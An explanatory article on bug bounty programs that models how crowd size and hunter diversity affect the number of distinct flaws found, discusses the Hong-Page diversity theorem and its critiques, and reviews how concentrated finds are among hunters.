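# Crowd size, diversity and diminishing returns in bug bounties and AI red teaming

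## What is a bug bounty, and what does "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" claim?

A bug bounty is an organisation's offer to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in its software, so that it can fix them before an attacker exploits them. An organisation's standing offer is called a program, and the people who answer it are called hunters. They are not its employees and come and go as they like. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) compares bounties with two older ways of looking for flaws: employing security experts and hiring outside firms for penetration tests, which are simulated attacks. Staff and testers are paid whether or not they find anything, while hunters do what *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens) describes as piecework, earning money only for each bug.

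Bug bounty payouts have become large. HackerOne (2026), which hosts programs for other organisations, counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft, which runs its own program, paid 562 hunters a record $20 million (Abdullahi, 2026).

Much of the case for paying a crowd to find bugs rests on the slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which the programmer Eric Raymond coined in the 1990s for open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone may read. Bounty programs keep dated records of who found what, which are some of the best evidence on whether larger or more varied crowds find more bugs. Interpreting these records takes some knowledge of how a discovered bug gets recorded.

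### From discovery to payment

In an invented example, a hunter testing an online shop notices that the web address of her invoice ends in a number. She changes the number, and another customer's invoice appears. Before going further, she checks the program's scope, the list of systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Akgul and colleagues found that hunters saw scope as the top factor separating one program from another. The shop's invoices are in scope, so she submits a report with the steps that reproduce the flaw.

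The next step is triage, which means checking incoming reports to decide which are real, new and serious. HackerOne's co-founder Rice (2026) explains in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that an AI system now does the platform's initial sorting alongside human analysts. The organisation's own staff then check the reports again. *HackerOne Process*, published by the software company GitLab, describes how its staff review the platform's validation, decide whether the report is out of scope or a duplicate, score its severity on a standard scale, and open a task for the engineers with a due date. The report counts as resolved once the engineers have fixed the flaw. The hunter's reward depends largely on severity. In 2021 the median reward for a critical bug on HackerOne was around $3,000, according to Wachs (2022) in *Making Markets for Information Security*.

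Most reports do not get that far. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, and by Rice's account only about a quarter were valid, meaning real flaws that the organisation accepts as within scope. The platform also keeps a reputation score for each hunter, which helps to decide who gets invited to other programs. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the ways in which a report can end:

| Final state | Meaning | Change in reputation |
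|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The organisation has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The report is accurate but calls for no action, often because the flaw is out of scope or the organisation accepts the risk | 0 |
| Duplicate | The organisation already knew of the flaw | +2, 0 or −5, depending on whether the original report ended as resolved, informative or not applicable |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw | −5 |
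| Spam | The report describes no real flaw, or is abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

Now suppose that another hunter had reported the invoice flaw two days earlier. Her report is just as accurate and took just as much work, but it is a duplicate, and she will probably earn nothing for it. The platform Cantina states the usual rule in Rao's *Does it matter who submitted the finding first*: a bounty goes to the first valid report of an issue, and later reports of the same issue get no payment. (Cantina's time-limited contests work differently, and score a find the same whenever it arrives.)

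Deciding what counts as "the same issue" takes judgement. The platform Bugcrowd advises its customers, in *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, to count a report as a separate bug if it requires a separate change to the code. Ten places where an attacker can slip commands into a database count as ten bugs, because each needs its own fix. Fifteen pages where an attacker can plant a script through a total of three faulty parameters usually count as three. Fifty pages without protection against forged requests may count as only one if the site has no such protection anywhere, since a single change can fix them all. Under this rule, the 75 observations in these examples would count as 14 bugs. An organisation that grouped more reports together would log fewer bugs from the same software, so totals from different programs are only roughly comparable.

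### Public and invitation-only programs

Platforms are companies, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, that host many programs and bring hunters to them. Any hunter can report to a public program, but a private program is visible only to hunters invited by the platform or the organisation. HackerOne starts every program as private and warns, in *Private vs. Public Programs*, that reports can increase five- to tenfold when a program goes public. It suggests that an organisation invite more than 100 hunters and handle at least ten reports before going public.

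Some arrangements fall in between. Node.js, an open-source project, received over 30 reports in the month to mid-January, many of them poor, and began to require a minimum track record from submitters, with a small allowance for newcomers. The code-hosting company GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). People disagree about which arrangement gets better results.

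How platforms invite hunters makes the records harder to interpret. According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, the company checks every day whether a private program has received its target number of reports over the past 30 days, and invites more hunters only if it has fallen short. A program may therefore have a big crowd because its earlier hunters were finding little, so comparing crowd sizes with finds across such programs could make extra hunters seem less valuable than they are.

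Secrecy also makes bug bounties hard to study. *If your bug bounty program is private why do you have it* (2018), written by a bug hunter, compares the platforms to icebergs because invited hunters may not even reveal that a private program exists. Wachs collected about 124,000 publicly listed reports from HackerOne and estimated that they made up around 20% of all the vulnerabilities the company handled. Most published research therefore describes only this public share.

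### From Netscape to the platforms

Netscape, which made an early web browser, opened the first bug bounty program, called "Bugs Bounty", in October 1995. According to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), it offered $1,000 for each severe security bug in the test version of Navigator 2.0 and merchandise for lesser ones, and rewarded only the first person to report each bug. A company spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that Netscape wanted to "harness the intelligence of all the people out there on the Internet". Netscape also wanted flaws kept quiet, and Wachs notes that it paid only if the finder did not go public. Hackers had been publishing flaws in full, including several of Netscape's, on a mailing list called Bugtraq, partly out of frustration with firms that ignored them or reported them to the authorities.

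Few firms followed at first. The security company iDefense started a program in 2002, according to Dark Reading's *The Bug Bounty Model*. In 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser, offered $500 for each critical bug. Google and Facebook started theirs only in 2010 and 2011. Wachs blames the delay on mistrust between strangers. A firm could claim it already knew of a flaw, or could underpay, and the hunter had little means of checking. Platforms reduced this mistrust by publishing how quickly each program responds and how much it pays, and by giving hunters a track record that firms could inspect. By June 2015 the platform HackerOne had more than 250 customers (Fortune, 2015). Rewards have grown too, and exceptional finds in OpenAI's program can now earn up to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

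### Raymond's claim and its readings

The slogan comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), an essay first presented at a Linux conference in May 1997. The essay contrasts software that a small group builds in seclusion, like a cathedral, with software like the Linux operating system, which thousands of volunteers were improving in public. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* first states the claim in a longer and more careful form: "Given a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base ..." It then gives the line about eyeballs as a less formal version and calls it "Linus's Law", after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The short version leaves out the word "almost" and the co-developers, who can read and change the code. It also calls bugs "shallow", where the longer version says that problems will be characterized quickly.

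In its weakest form, the claim is that someone will notice each bug. Raymond first wrote that every problem would be "transparent to somebody", but Torvalds wanted to separate finding a problem from understanding it. He objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and said that finding is harder. Raymond argues that crowds notice more bugs because of their variety as well as their numbers. Each newcomer stresses the program differently and brings different tools, so even the deepest bug is more likely to be easy for somebody.

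A further claim is that the fix for each bug will be obvious to someone. Bounty records can hardly test this, because hunters find the flaws and the organisation's engineers fix them. The records do show that submissions can grow faster than fixes. By Rice's figures, submissions to HackerOne in March 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier, while organisations were fixing only about 19% more.

Many people take the saying to mean something even stronger, that with enough searchers no bugs will remain. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* comes close to this when it cites Raymond for the view that more searchers help to minimise the number of vulnerabilities. Raymond wrote only "almost every", though his main evidence leans towards the stronger claim. He argued that if the law were false, undiscovered deep bugs should by then have brought Linux down, but it ran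 for months or years without stopping. This is a weak test for security. Long uptimes show that few bugs crash the machine in ordinary use, but a security flaw can cause no trouble until an attacker sends input that no ordinary user would. Heartbleed went unnoticed in the widely used OpenSSL library for two years. The blog post *Shallow bugs versus reported bugs* distinguishes people who read the code from people who only use the program and run into trouble. Only the readers, or people who attack the program on purpose, are likely to find a flaw that doesn't affect ordinary use.

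Bounties also differ from the Linux of the 1990s in two ways that affect Raymond's argument. Raymond thought that duplicated effort was almost never a problem, because frequent releases spread each fix before many others could run into the same bug. Bounty hunters usually cannot see one another's reports while a flaw is open, and HackerOne's 2026 figures put the average time to resolve a report at 62 days, down from 135. Others therefore have about two months in which they can repeat the work without reward. Many hunters also test websites from outside, without access to the code. Raymond wrote in a chapter added to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* in 2000 that bug reports from users who do not know the source tend to be of little use. He meant ordinary users, and a skilled hunter gives far more detail, but the "eyeballs" in his claim belonged mostly to people reading source code.

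### Found, added and unfound

People often confuse three quantities when they argue about crowds: the total number of bugs found, the number that one more hunter would add, and the number still unfound. Suppose a piece of software has 100 bugs, though nobody knows the number. Ten hunters find 40 different ones. An eleventh joins and finds 12, of which the others had already found 10. The total is now 42, the eleventh hunter added 2, and 58 remain. In symbols, if the software has *B* bugs and *n* hunters have found *D*(*n*) different ones, *B* − *D*(*n*) remain, and one more hunter would add *D*(*n*+1) − *D*(*n*).

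More than half the flaws are still there, but the organisation might think its software is nearly clean because the eleventh hunter found only 2 new ones. The eleven hunters may be correlated searchers, people who tend to find and miss the same bugs.

A program's records give the total, subject to its counting rule. Walshe and Simpson, for example, calculated that an average HackerOne program received 156 valid reports a year. It is much harder to tell from the records how much one more hunter adds. They omit people who search and find nothing, so they lack a true count of searchers, let alone of hours. Credit also depends on speed. If the eleventh hunter in the example had been the quickest, the program would have credited her with 12 bugs, even though it would have missed only 2 of them without her.

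Bugs that nobody has found don't appear in a bounty's records, but the records can hint at how many remain. One hint is rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else has already found. If hunters keep sending in the same bugs, they have probably found most of what people like them can find, though people unlike them might find more. A slowdown in reports is another hint, but it is easy to misread. In an oral history published by the security company Duo, one manager recalled that a year of weekly penetration tests turned up about 80 vulnerabilities, with fewer and fewer as time went on. This made the team confident as it prepared to open a bounty, although the tests had shown only what penetration testers could find. Google's *Launching Your VDP*, a guide for organisations that want to take in reports from outsiders, tells them to expect reports to dwindle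 after they have invited a hundred or a few hundred hunters, and to prepare for another possible spike when they open to the public.

### Power laws

Studies of hunters and crowds often describe their results with a power law, a relation between two quantities *x* and *y* of the form *y* = *C* × *x*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* are constants. Multiplying *x* by ten always changes *y* by the same factor, whether *x* starts at 1 or 1,000.

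If hunters' individual records follow a power law, a few are very large and most are small. Suppose 10,000 hunters have at least one find each, and each tenfold increase in finds is reached by a tenth as many hunters. Then 1,000 of them have at least 10 finds, 100 have at least 100, and 10 have at least 1,000. Human height doesn't vary this much, since no adult is ten times as tall as another. Concentration is the degree to which a small share of hunters accounts for a large share of the finds. When it is high, the average is a poor guide to any one hunter's record. Microsoft's $20 million averages about $35,600 for each of its 562 hunters, but if their earnings follow a power law, most received far less.

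The same formula can relate the size of a crowd to the total number of bugs it finds. Finding twice as many bugs takes twice as many hunters if the exponent is 1, and four times as many if it is 0.5. If 100 hunters found 50 bugs with an exponent of 0.5, 200 would find about 71, 300 about 87 and 400 would find 100. The second, third and fourth hundred hunters would therefore add about 21, 16 and 13 bugs. The additions keep shrinking but never reach zero, and the curve has no ceiling that would show how many bugs the software holds.

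## Why would each extra hunter add less, and why would different hunters add more?

Each extra hunter tends to add less, even if all of them are equally skilled and work equally hard. Almost everyone reports the easy bugs, so later hunters spend much of their effort finding them again. A small probability model shows how quickly each hunter's contribution shrinks and how much this depends on how similar the hunters are.

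### A model of independent hunters

Let *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the probability that hunter *i* finds bug *j*, and suppose that one hunter's success or failure has no effect on another's. Hunter *i* misses the bug with probability 1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>. To get the probability that everyone misses it, multiply these chances together. The probability that at least one hunter finds it is 1 minus that product, and adding this up over all the bugs gives the number of different bugs that the crowd should expect to find:

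expected *D* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [1 − Π<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)]

Suppose 20 of a program's 100 bugs are easy and 80 are hard. An average hunter has a 50% chance of finding each easy bug and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. On her own, she would find an average of 20 × 0.5 = 10 easy bugs and 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 hard ones, or 11.6 in all.

Ten such hunters all miss a given easy bug with probability 0.5<sup>10</sup>, about one in a thousand, so together they find nearly all 20. They all miss a given hard bug with probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, about 0.82, so they find only 14.6 of the 80. In total, they submit 116 reports but find only 34.6 different bugs, so 70% of the reports are duplicates.

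| Average hunters | Expected reports | Different bugs found | Bugs that one more hunter would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 18.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 58 | 27.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 116 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| 33 | 383 | 58.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1,160 | 89.4 | 0.2 |

The number of new bugs each hunter adds falls steeply at first, as the easy bugs run out, and then much more slowly. From about the sixth hunter on, nearly every new bug is a hard one, and the crowd has found few of those so far. If an organisation stopped inviting hunters after seeing the number drop from 11.6 to 1.8, 71 of its 100 bugs would still be undiscovered.

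Suppose an expert finds each easy bug with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.2. Her expected total is 18 + 16 = 34 bugs, almost as many as ten average hunters would find together. Three such experts working independently would find an expected 59 different bugs, about as many as 33 average hunters. The organisation would pay for about the same number of bugs either way, but it would have to triage 383 reports from the average hunters and only 102 from the experts.

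The experts' advantage comes almost entirely from the hard bugs. If they were better only at finding the easy ones, and had the same 2% chance as everyone else of finding each of the rest, three experts would find 24.7 bugs on average, and four average hunters would match them.

### Correlated searchers

The hunters in this model have the same skills, but luck makes their finds differ. Ten hunters who always found the same bugs would expect to find only 11.6 between them, the same as one hunter. Real hunters' finds probably overlap more than in the model but not completely, since many of them use the same tools and learn from the same published reports. Similarly, according to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), AI models from one family are substantially more correlated with each other than with models from other families.

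Hunters can also differ in what they are good at. Suppose the 80 hard bugs come in ten kinds, with eight bugs of each, and each hunter understands only one kind. She has a 20% chance of finding each hard bug of that kind and no chance of finding the others. She still expects to find 1.6 hard bugs and 11.6 bugs overall, so her own record looks like an average hunter's. The following table compares groups of ten hunters who would each expect to find 11.6 bugs alone.

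| Ten hunters who | Different bugs found |
|---|---|
| always find the same bugs | 11.6 |
| all specialise in the same kind of hard bug | 27.1 |
| have the same skills and search independently | 34.6 |
| each specialise in a different kind of hard bug | 36.0 |
| have an 11.6% chance with every bug, none being easier than another | 70.9 |

Ten specialists of different kinds find about nine more bugs than ten of the same kind, though nobody could have predicted this from their individual records. The mixed group also finds slightly more bugs than the independent generalists, because its members never duplicate one another's hard bugs.

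The last row shows how much the outcome depends on some bugs being harder than others. A bug that one hunter has missed is probably a hard one, so the next hunter will probably miss it too. Without accounting for this, someone who knew only that an average hunter finds 11.6% of the bugs might expect ten of them to find 71, about twice the true figure. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows more generally that repeated runs of a single fault-finding method are not statistically independent. It builds on earlier results showing that when several versions of a program run side by side, deliberately different versions can do better than independence would predict, as the ten different specialists do here.

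The model also assumes a fixed stock of bugs and a fixed amount of effort from each hunter. New code brings new bugs, which would slow the decline in what each extra hunter adds. If hunters search less because they expect duplicates in a big crowd, each *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> falls as the crowd grows, and the additions shrink faster. Under the model's assumptions, doubling a crowd of similar hunters can at most double its finds, so a power law fitted to those finds could not have an exponent above 1. If a set of programs shows a higher exponent, the cause must lie outside the model, such as larger systems attracting more hunters.

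### A new tester as a new environment

A single tester also runs into diminishing returns. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) start with a bug that affects a share ε of all possible tests. It survives *t* random tests with probability *e*<sup>−ε*t*</sup>, nearly the same as the (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of the model above. If the software had only one bug, its expected failure rate would fall exponentially as testing went on.

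Large systems improve much more slowly. The chance that the *t*-th test fails is about *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. Adams first measured this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. To get 10,000 hours between failures, a company has to test for at least 10,000 hours.

Brady and colleagues show that the slow pattern can come from adding up many fast ones. Common bugs disappear early and rare ones linger. The sum comes to *k*/*t* if the number of bugs with failure rates near ε is proportional to *k*/ε:

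failure rate after *t* tests = ∫ ε × (*k*/ε) × *e*<sup>−ε*t*</sup> *d*ε = *k*/*t*

A density of *k*/ε means that every tenfold band of rarity holds the same number of bugs. For example, as many bugs affect between one test in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as affect between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The number of bugs found therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. A tester who finds five bugs between her 100th and 1,000th tests should expect to find five more between her 1,000th and 10,000th, which is ten times as many tests.

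This assumes random tests, but real testers concentrate on the software's expected use or on areas they know, so bugs elsewhere remain. The "Murphy's law" in the paper's title refers to its proof that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests. A tester who finds fewer and fewer bugs has therefore learned almost nothing about how the software will behave when somebody else uses it.

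Brady and colleagues compare this with evolution, where a species that has adapted to its surroundings still carries defects that a change of surroundings would expose. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) extend the comparison to hunters in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. They suggest that each hunter's skills and mindset are a unique environment for the software, and they tested the idea on HackerOne's public records.

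The *k*/*t* pattern has better support than the benefit of a fresh tester. The pattern fits extensive measurements of commercial software. For the benefit, the 1999 paper relies on its authors' experience that when a debugging team reaches diminishing returns and passes the software on, the next tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. The paper doesn't measure how much testers differ, and the benefit depends on those differences. A hunter who looks where nobody else has looked finds bugs at the high rate of a new search, while one with the same habits as her predecessors starts at the lower rate they had already reached.

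The paper also recommends that testers work in parallel rather than one after another, because each will then find bugs more often. Bounty hunters already do this, though it produces more duplicates.

### Hong and Page's theorem

If different hunters find different bugs, an organisation might do better with a varied group than with a more skilled one. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants and can hire either 20 of the top scorers or 20 at random, and they give conditions under which the random 20 do better.

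Their main evidence is a computer simulation. It places 2,000 points around a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is an ordered list of three step lengths, each between 1 and 12, and it tries to reach a point with a high value. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks four points ahead, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until no step leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when all its members are stuck at the same point.

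Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers shared many of the same step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. With 20 solvers in each group, the random group's lead fell from about two points to one, because the top 20 were more varied than the top ten.

Hong and Page add a theorem to explain the result. It concerns a problem with a single best solution, and it has four main conditions:

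- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the group is short of the best solution, some solver in the population can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a random group is certain to beat an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger random pool. The proof relies on allowing the same solver to be drawn more than once. At each sticking point, a large enough random group will include someone who can help, so the relay always reaches the best solution. A large enough pool will contain so many copies of the single best solver that they fill the group of best solvers, which then gets stuck wherever that one solver does.

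Many people have used the theorem as a general argument for diversity. A brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces cited it, and *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) uses it to argue for varied groups of AI agents.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample uses two points of equal value. One solver moves from the first to the second and another moves back, so neither makes any progress. This still satisfies the formal version of the third condition, which requires only that some solver move. The theorem also needs the condition that no two points have the same value.

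Her charge of triviality is more serious, and she explains it with a die. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce each solver at least once, and 10,000 rolls will produce far more than fifty copies of the best one. The theorem then compares a team that includes all six solvers with fifty copies of the best one. The copies do no better than a single solver because they all repeat the same steps, so the full team's win is unsurprising. People could at least divide the work, but ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would, as Thompson puts it, paint the same wall ten times.

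Thompson also argued that the simulation had little to do with the theorem. Its solvers can easily all get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle, which breaks the third condition. She reproduced the simulation's result, but groups she chose for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the random groups had benefited from randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than from diversity.

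Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reply to this last point in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure compares the lists position by position, so it treats steps of 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from steps of 3, 1 and 2. A group can therefore score highly while trying few different step lengths. When Grim and colleagues chose groups to cover as many step lengths as possible, those groups beat the random ones. This is good evidence that coverage explains the result better than randomness does.

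They also confirmed the original finding. Nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They cite two replies to the rest of Thompson's critique. Page shows that the problem of ties is easy to fix, and Kuehn argues that Thompson's other points do little to weaken political theorists' use of the result.

However, Grim and colleagues found a different weakness. Because the values around the circle are random, a solver that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are only the luckiest. The researchers then made neighbouring points more alike so that skill carried over between problems. Once the values were smooth enough, the best solvers narrowly beat random groups (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random groups did better again when the solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

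Others question how much the Hong-Page theorem shows about diversity. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that a large enough random group in the theorem always contains the best solver and always agrees unanimously on the right answer. He also shows that the theorem may not hold if a second copy of the best solver can improve on the first one's work. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicate the models and conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

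Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the prediction held when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

A modest reading of the theorem still holds. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes the theorem to show that choosing the best individuals does not logically guarantee the best team. It does not establish how often a real organisation would do better by choosing differently.

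### What the dispute means for bug hunting

The theorem's third condition would mean that, for every bug, at least one hunter in the population could find it. This is the weakest form of Raymond's claim about eyeballs, and the theorem can't be evidence for it because the theorem assumes it.

The argument about copies matters more. In the detection model, ten independent average hunters are expected to find 34.6 bugs, while ten experts who always find the same ones are expected to find 34.0. The average hunters do slightly better, as Hong and Page would predict. But ten independent experts are expected to find 91.4. Even if ten experts overlapped so much that they found only as many bugs as two independent experts, they would still be expected to find 48.6. With these numbers, the average hunters find more only if the experts are almost perfect copies of one another. *Does (mis)communication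 mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives a reason to expect some similarity, since the best ways of searching tend to resemble one another on all but the most rugged problems. Finding out how similar expert hunters are in practice requires looking at the bounty records.

Hunters also rarely pick up where another left off, because they usually can't see one another's open reports. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to combining people's tools, and contrasts this with "portfolio effects", the gains from spreading bets. A bounty program gets mostly the portfolio effect, since it collects what each hunter finds separately.

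One advantage of working separately, though, is that bounty hunters don't have to persuade each other. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that when only a minority of the AI agents in a group started with the right answer, discussion often replaced it with a wrong one. In a bug bounty, if one hunter in a thousand finds a flaw, her report is enough, provided the triage team recognises it.

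Hong and Page also point out, independently of their theorem, that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it. Suppose ten average hunters are already at work, and an outsider joins who can't find any of the easy bugs but has a 50% chance of finding each of six hard ones. On average, she would find only 3 bugs, but about 2.5 of them would be new. An eleventh average hunter would find 11.6 bugs, of which 1.3 would be new. A program that chose people by how many bugs they had found before would invite the average hunter.

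## How much of the work is done by a few hunters?

A program that chose hunters by their past finds would miss few bugs if a handful of people found nearly everything. The main evidence that they do comes from *Fixing a Hole*, a chapter by Ellis, Huang, Siegel, Moussouris and Houghton in the book *New solutions for cybersecurity* (Shrobe, Shrier and Pentland, 2018). The study, which received funding from Facebook, covered 61 HackerOne programs (including those of Twitter, Slack and Coinbase) over 23 months and Facebook's own program over 45 months.

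*On Bounties and Boffins*, a commentary by the security company Trail of Bits, combines the two sets of records. The 7% of hunters with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties, and the other 93% earned 2,523. The top 1% were six people on HackerOne, with 161 bounties, and seven at Facebook, with 274. If those 13 people are 1% of the total, the records cover roughly 1,300 hunters. About 90 of them averaged 18 bounties each, while the other 1,200 or so averaged two.

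The less productive 93% of hunters earned 61% of the bounties, and the top 1% earned about 10%. Trail of Bits concludes that "only an elite few are getting the work done", but this is true only of individual productivity.

### What the top hunters earned

Even the most productive hunters in these records did not earn much. Facebook's top seven averaged 0.87 bugs a month and $34,255 a year, which Trail of Bits compares to the pay of a pest control worker in Mississippi. HackerOne's top six averaged 1.17 bugs a month and $16,544 a year.

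These averages probably understate what a hunter could earn while active. Facebook's top seven found about 39 bugs each, and the figure of 0.87 a month spreads those bugs over all 45 months, whether or not the hunters were active throughout. One Facebook hunter in the chapter's notes earned $183,000 in 21 months, or about $104,000 a year. Spread over 45 months, that would be only $48,800 a year. The HackerOne figure also excludes whatever the six earned from programs outside the study.

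The top hunters' earnings later rose. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* counted six hunters with more than $1 million in lifetime rewards, and FutureCIO reports that more than 50 had each made at least $100,000 in a single year. Neither figure gives the top hunters' share of all finds.

### How concentration varies

Other records also show a small group of very productive hunters, but the group's share of the finds varies widely. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) examined 16,446 reports by 3,254 hunters on Wooyun, a Chinese platform that at the time rewarded hunters mainly with prestige. According to *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015), 191 of these hunters submitted about half of the reports, averaging 43 each. The other 3,063 submitted the rest,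 averaging about three each.

*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) identified 2,504 hunters from the public halls of fame of 82 programs, after merging the different names that one person had used. About 60% had a single bounty, and the top 20% had earned 64% of all bounties. The true concentration was probably higher, because some programs listed contributors without saying how many bugs each had found, and the paper counted each of these listings as one contribution, even if the hunter had found many bugs.

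The most unequal record comes from Open Bug Bounty, a platform that accepts reports about any website, whether or not the owner has asked for them, and pays nothing itself. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, counted 158,794 flaws reported by 703 hunters between 2015 and October 2017. One hunter reported more than 23,000. The average was 226 flaws per hunter, but the median was ten, and about 19% of hunters reported just one. The half of hunters who reported ten or fewer can have supplied at most about 3,500 flaws between them, or 2% of the total.

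| Records | Hunters with a find | Most productive group | Its share of finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne and Facebook | about 1,300 | top 1% | 10% |
| HackerOne and Facebook | about 1,300 | top 7% | 39% |
| Wooyun | 3,254 | top 6% | about 50% |
| 82 programs with halls of fame | 2,504 | top 20% | 64% |
| Open Bug Bounty | 703 | one hunter | over 14% |
| Open Bug Bounty | 703 | top half | at least 97% |

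Unlike hunters in an ordinary program, those on Open Bug Bounty reported almost entirely one kind of flaw. All but 38 of the flaws were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. A hunter with an automated scanner can look for this flaw across the whole web, and Ruohonen and Allodi argue that people could not have found so many by hand. Only about 26% of the affected domains had more than one reported flaw. The top hunter's 23,000 finds may therefore have come from applying much the same technique to thousands of sites. An organisation with one website could not expect nearly as many from the same person.

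The top hunters probably earn a larger share of the money than their share of the bugs. According to Trail of Bits, the most prolific group in *Fixing a Hole* also reported the most critical and best-paid bugs. Payments vary widely. Among the publicly visible HackerOne payments that Wachs collected, the mean was $1,047 and the median $300. On Wooyun, though, the prolific group's bugs were only slightly more severe than everyone else's.

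HackerOne reports that hunters who return to the same program account for most of the resolved reports and an even larger share of the bounties. It also found that the average payment rises with each additional bug a hunter reports to a program, and took this as a sign that hunters improve as they get to know the code. But some of the rise may occur because less successful hunters give up, which leaves only the more successful ones in the averages for later reports.

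### Registered and active hunters

Platforms often advertise many more hunters than actually search for bugs. Trail of Bits cites HackerOne's claim that over 300,000 people had signed up, and points out that that figure includes abandoned accounts and people who have never found a bug. Wachs found only 14,371 hunters credited in the platform's public reports over nearly eight years, though some others must have worked only in private programs. HackerOne's post about returning hunters drew on just over 2,500 active hunters. An average program had 16 participants a month, six of whom were returning, while the programs with the highest participation averaged 56.

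How unequal the work looks depends on who is counted as a hunter. Even if Wachs's 14,371 hunters had all found the same number of bugs, counting all 300,000 accounts as hunters would make it look as if fewer than 5% of hunters found all the bugs. Counting only people who found a bug understates the inequality, because it leaves out those who searched and found nothing.

CRN's *The Bug Bounty Business* says that HackerOne has more than 160,000 hunters and that roughly 12% of hunters there make at least $20,000 a year. If both figures referred to the same people, 19,200 hunters would be earning a total of at least $384 million a year. That is more than four times HackerOne's total bounties in the year to June 2026, so the 12% must be a share of a much smaller group.

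### Why some hunters find so many more

*Fixing a Hole* offers three possible explanations for the gap: hunters improve with practice, some have more raw talent, and some are professionals while others are hobbyists. Trail of Bits adds that a few top accounts may belong to teams, or to specialists who set up scanners and alerts for new programs.

Differences in hours alone could produce a large gap in how many bugs hunters find. If finds keep pace with hours, someone who hunts for 40 hours a week will find about 40 times as many bugs as an equally skilled person who hunts for one. But bug counts are a poor guide to hours, because the time spent on each bug varies. Hata and colleagues surveyed seven active hunters and found that those who worked across many programs spent at most half a day finding and reporting a bug, while those who kept to particular programs, such as Firefox's and Chromium's,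 mostly took between a day and a week. One of them put in only a few hours personally but used days or weeks of computer time.

Pure chance can't explain much of this concentration. If luck alone had decided who found each of the 4,145 bugs in *Fixing a Hole*, we would expect only about two of the 1,300 hunters to have found ten or more, but about 90 did. Early luck can lead to more finds, though, because an early find improves a hunter's chance of being invited to private programs. Suppose that equally skilled hunters each start with one find and then find bugs at a rate proportional to their totals so far. With the same average number of finds per hunter, we would expect about 44 to reach ten. That is only about half the real number, but it shows that early luck can have a large effect on a ranking.

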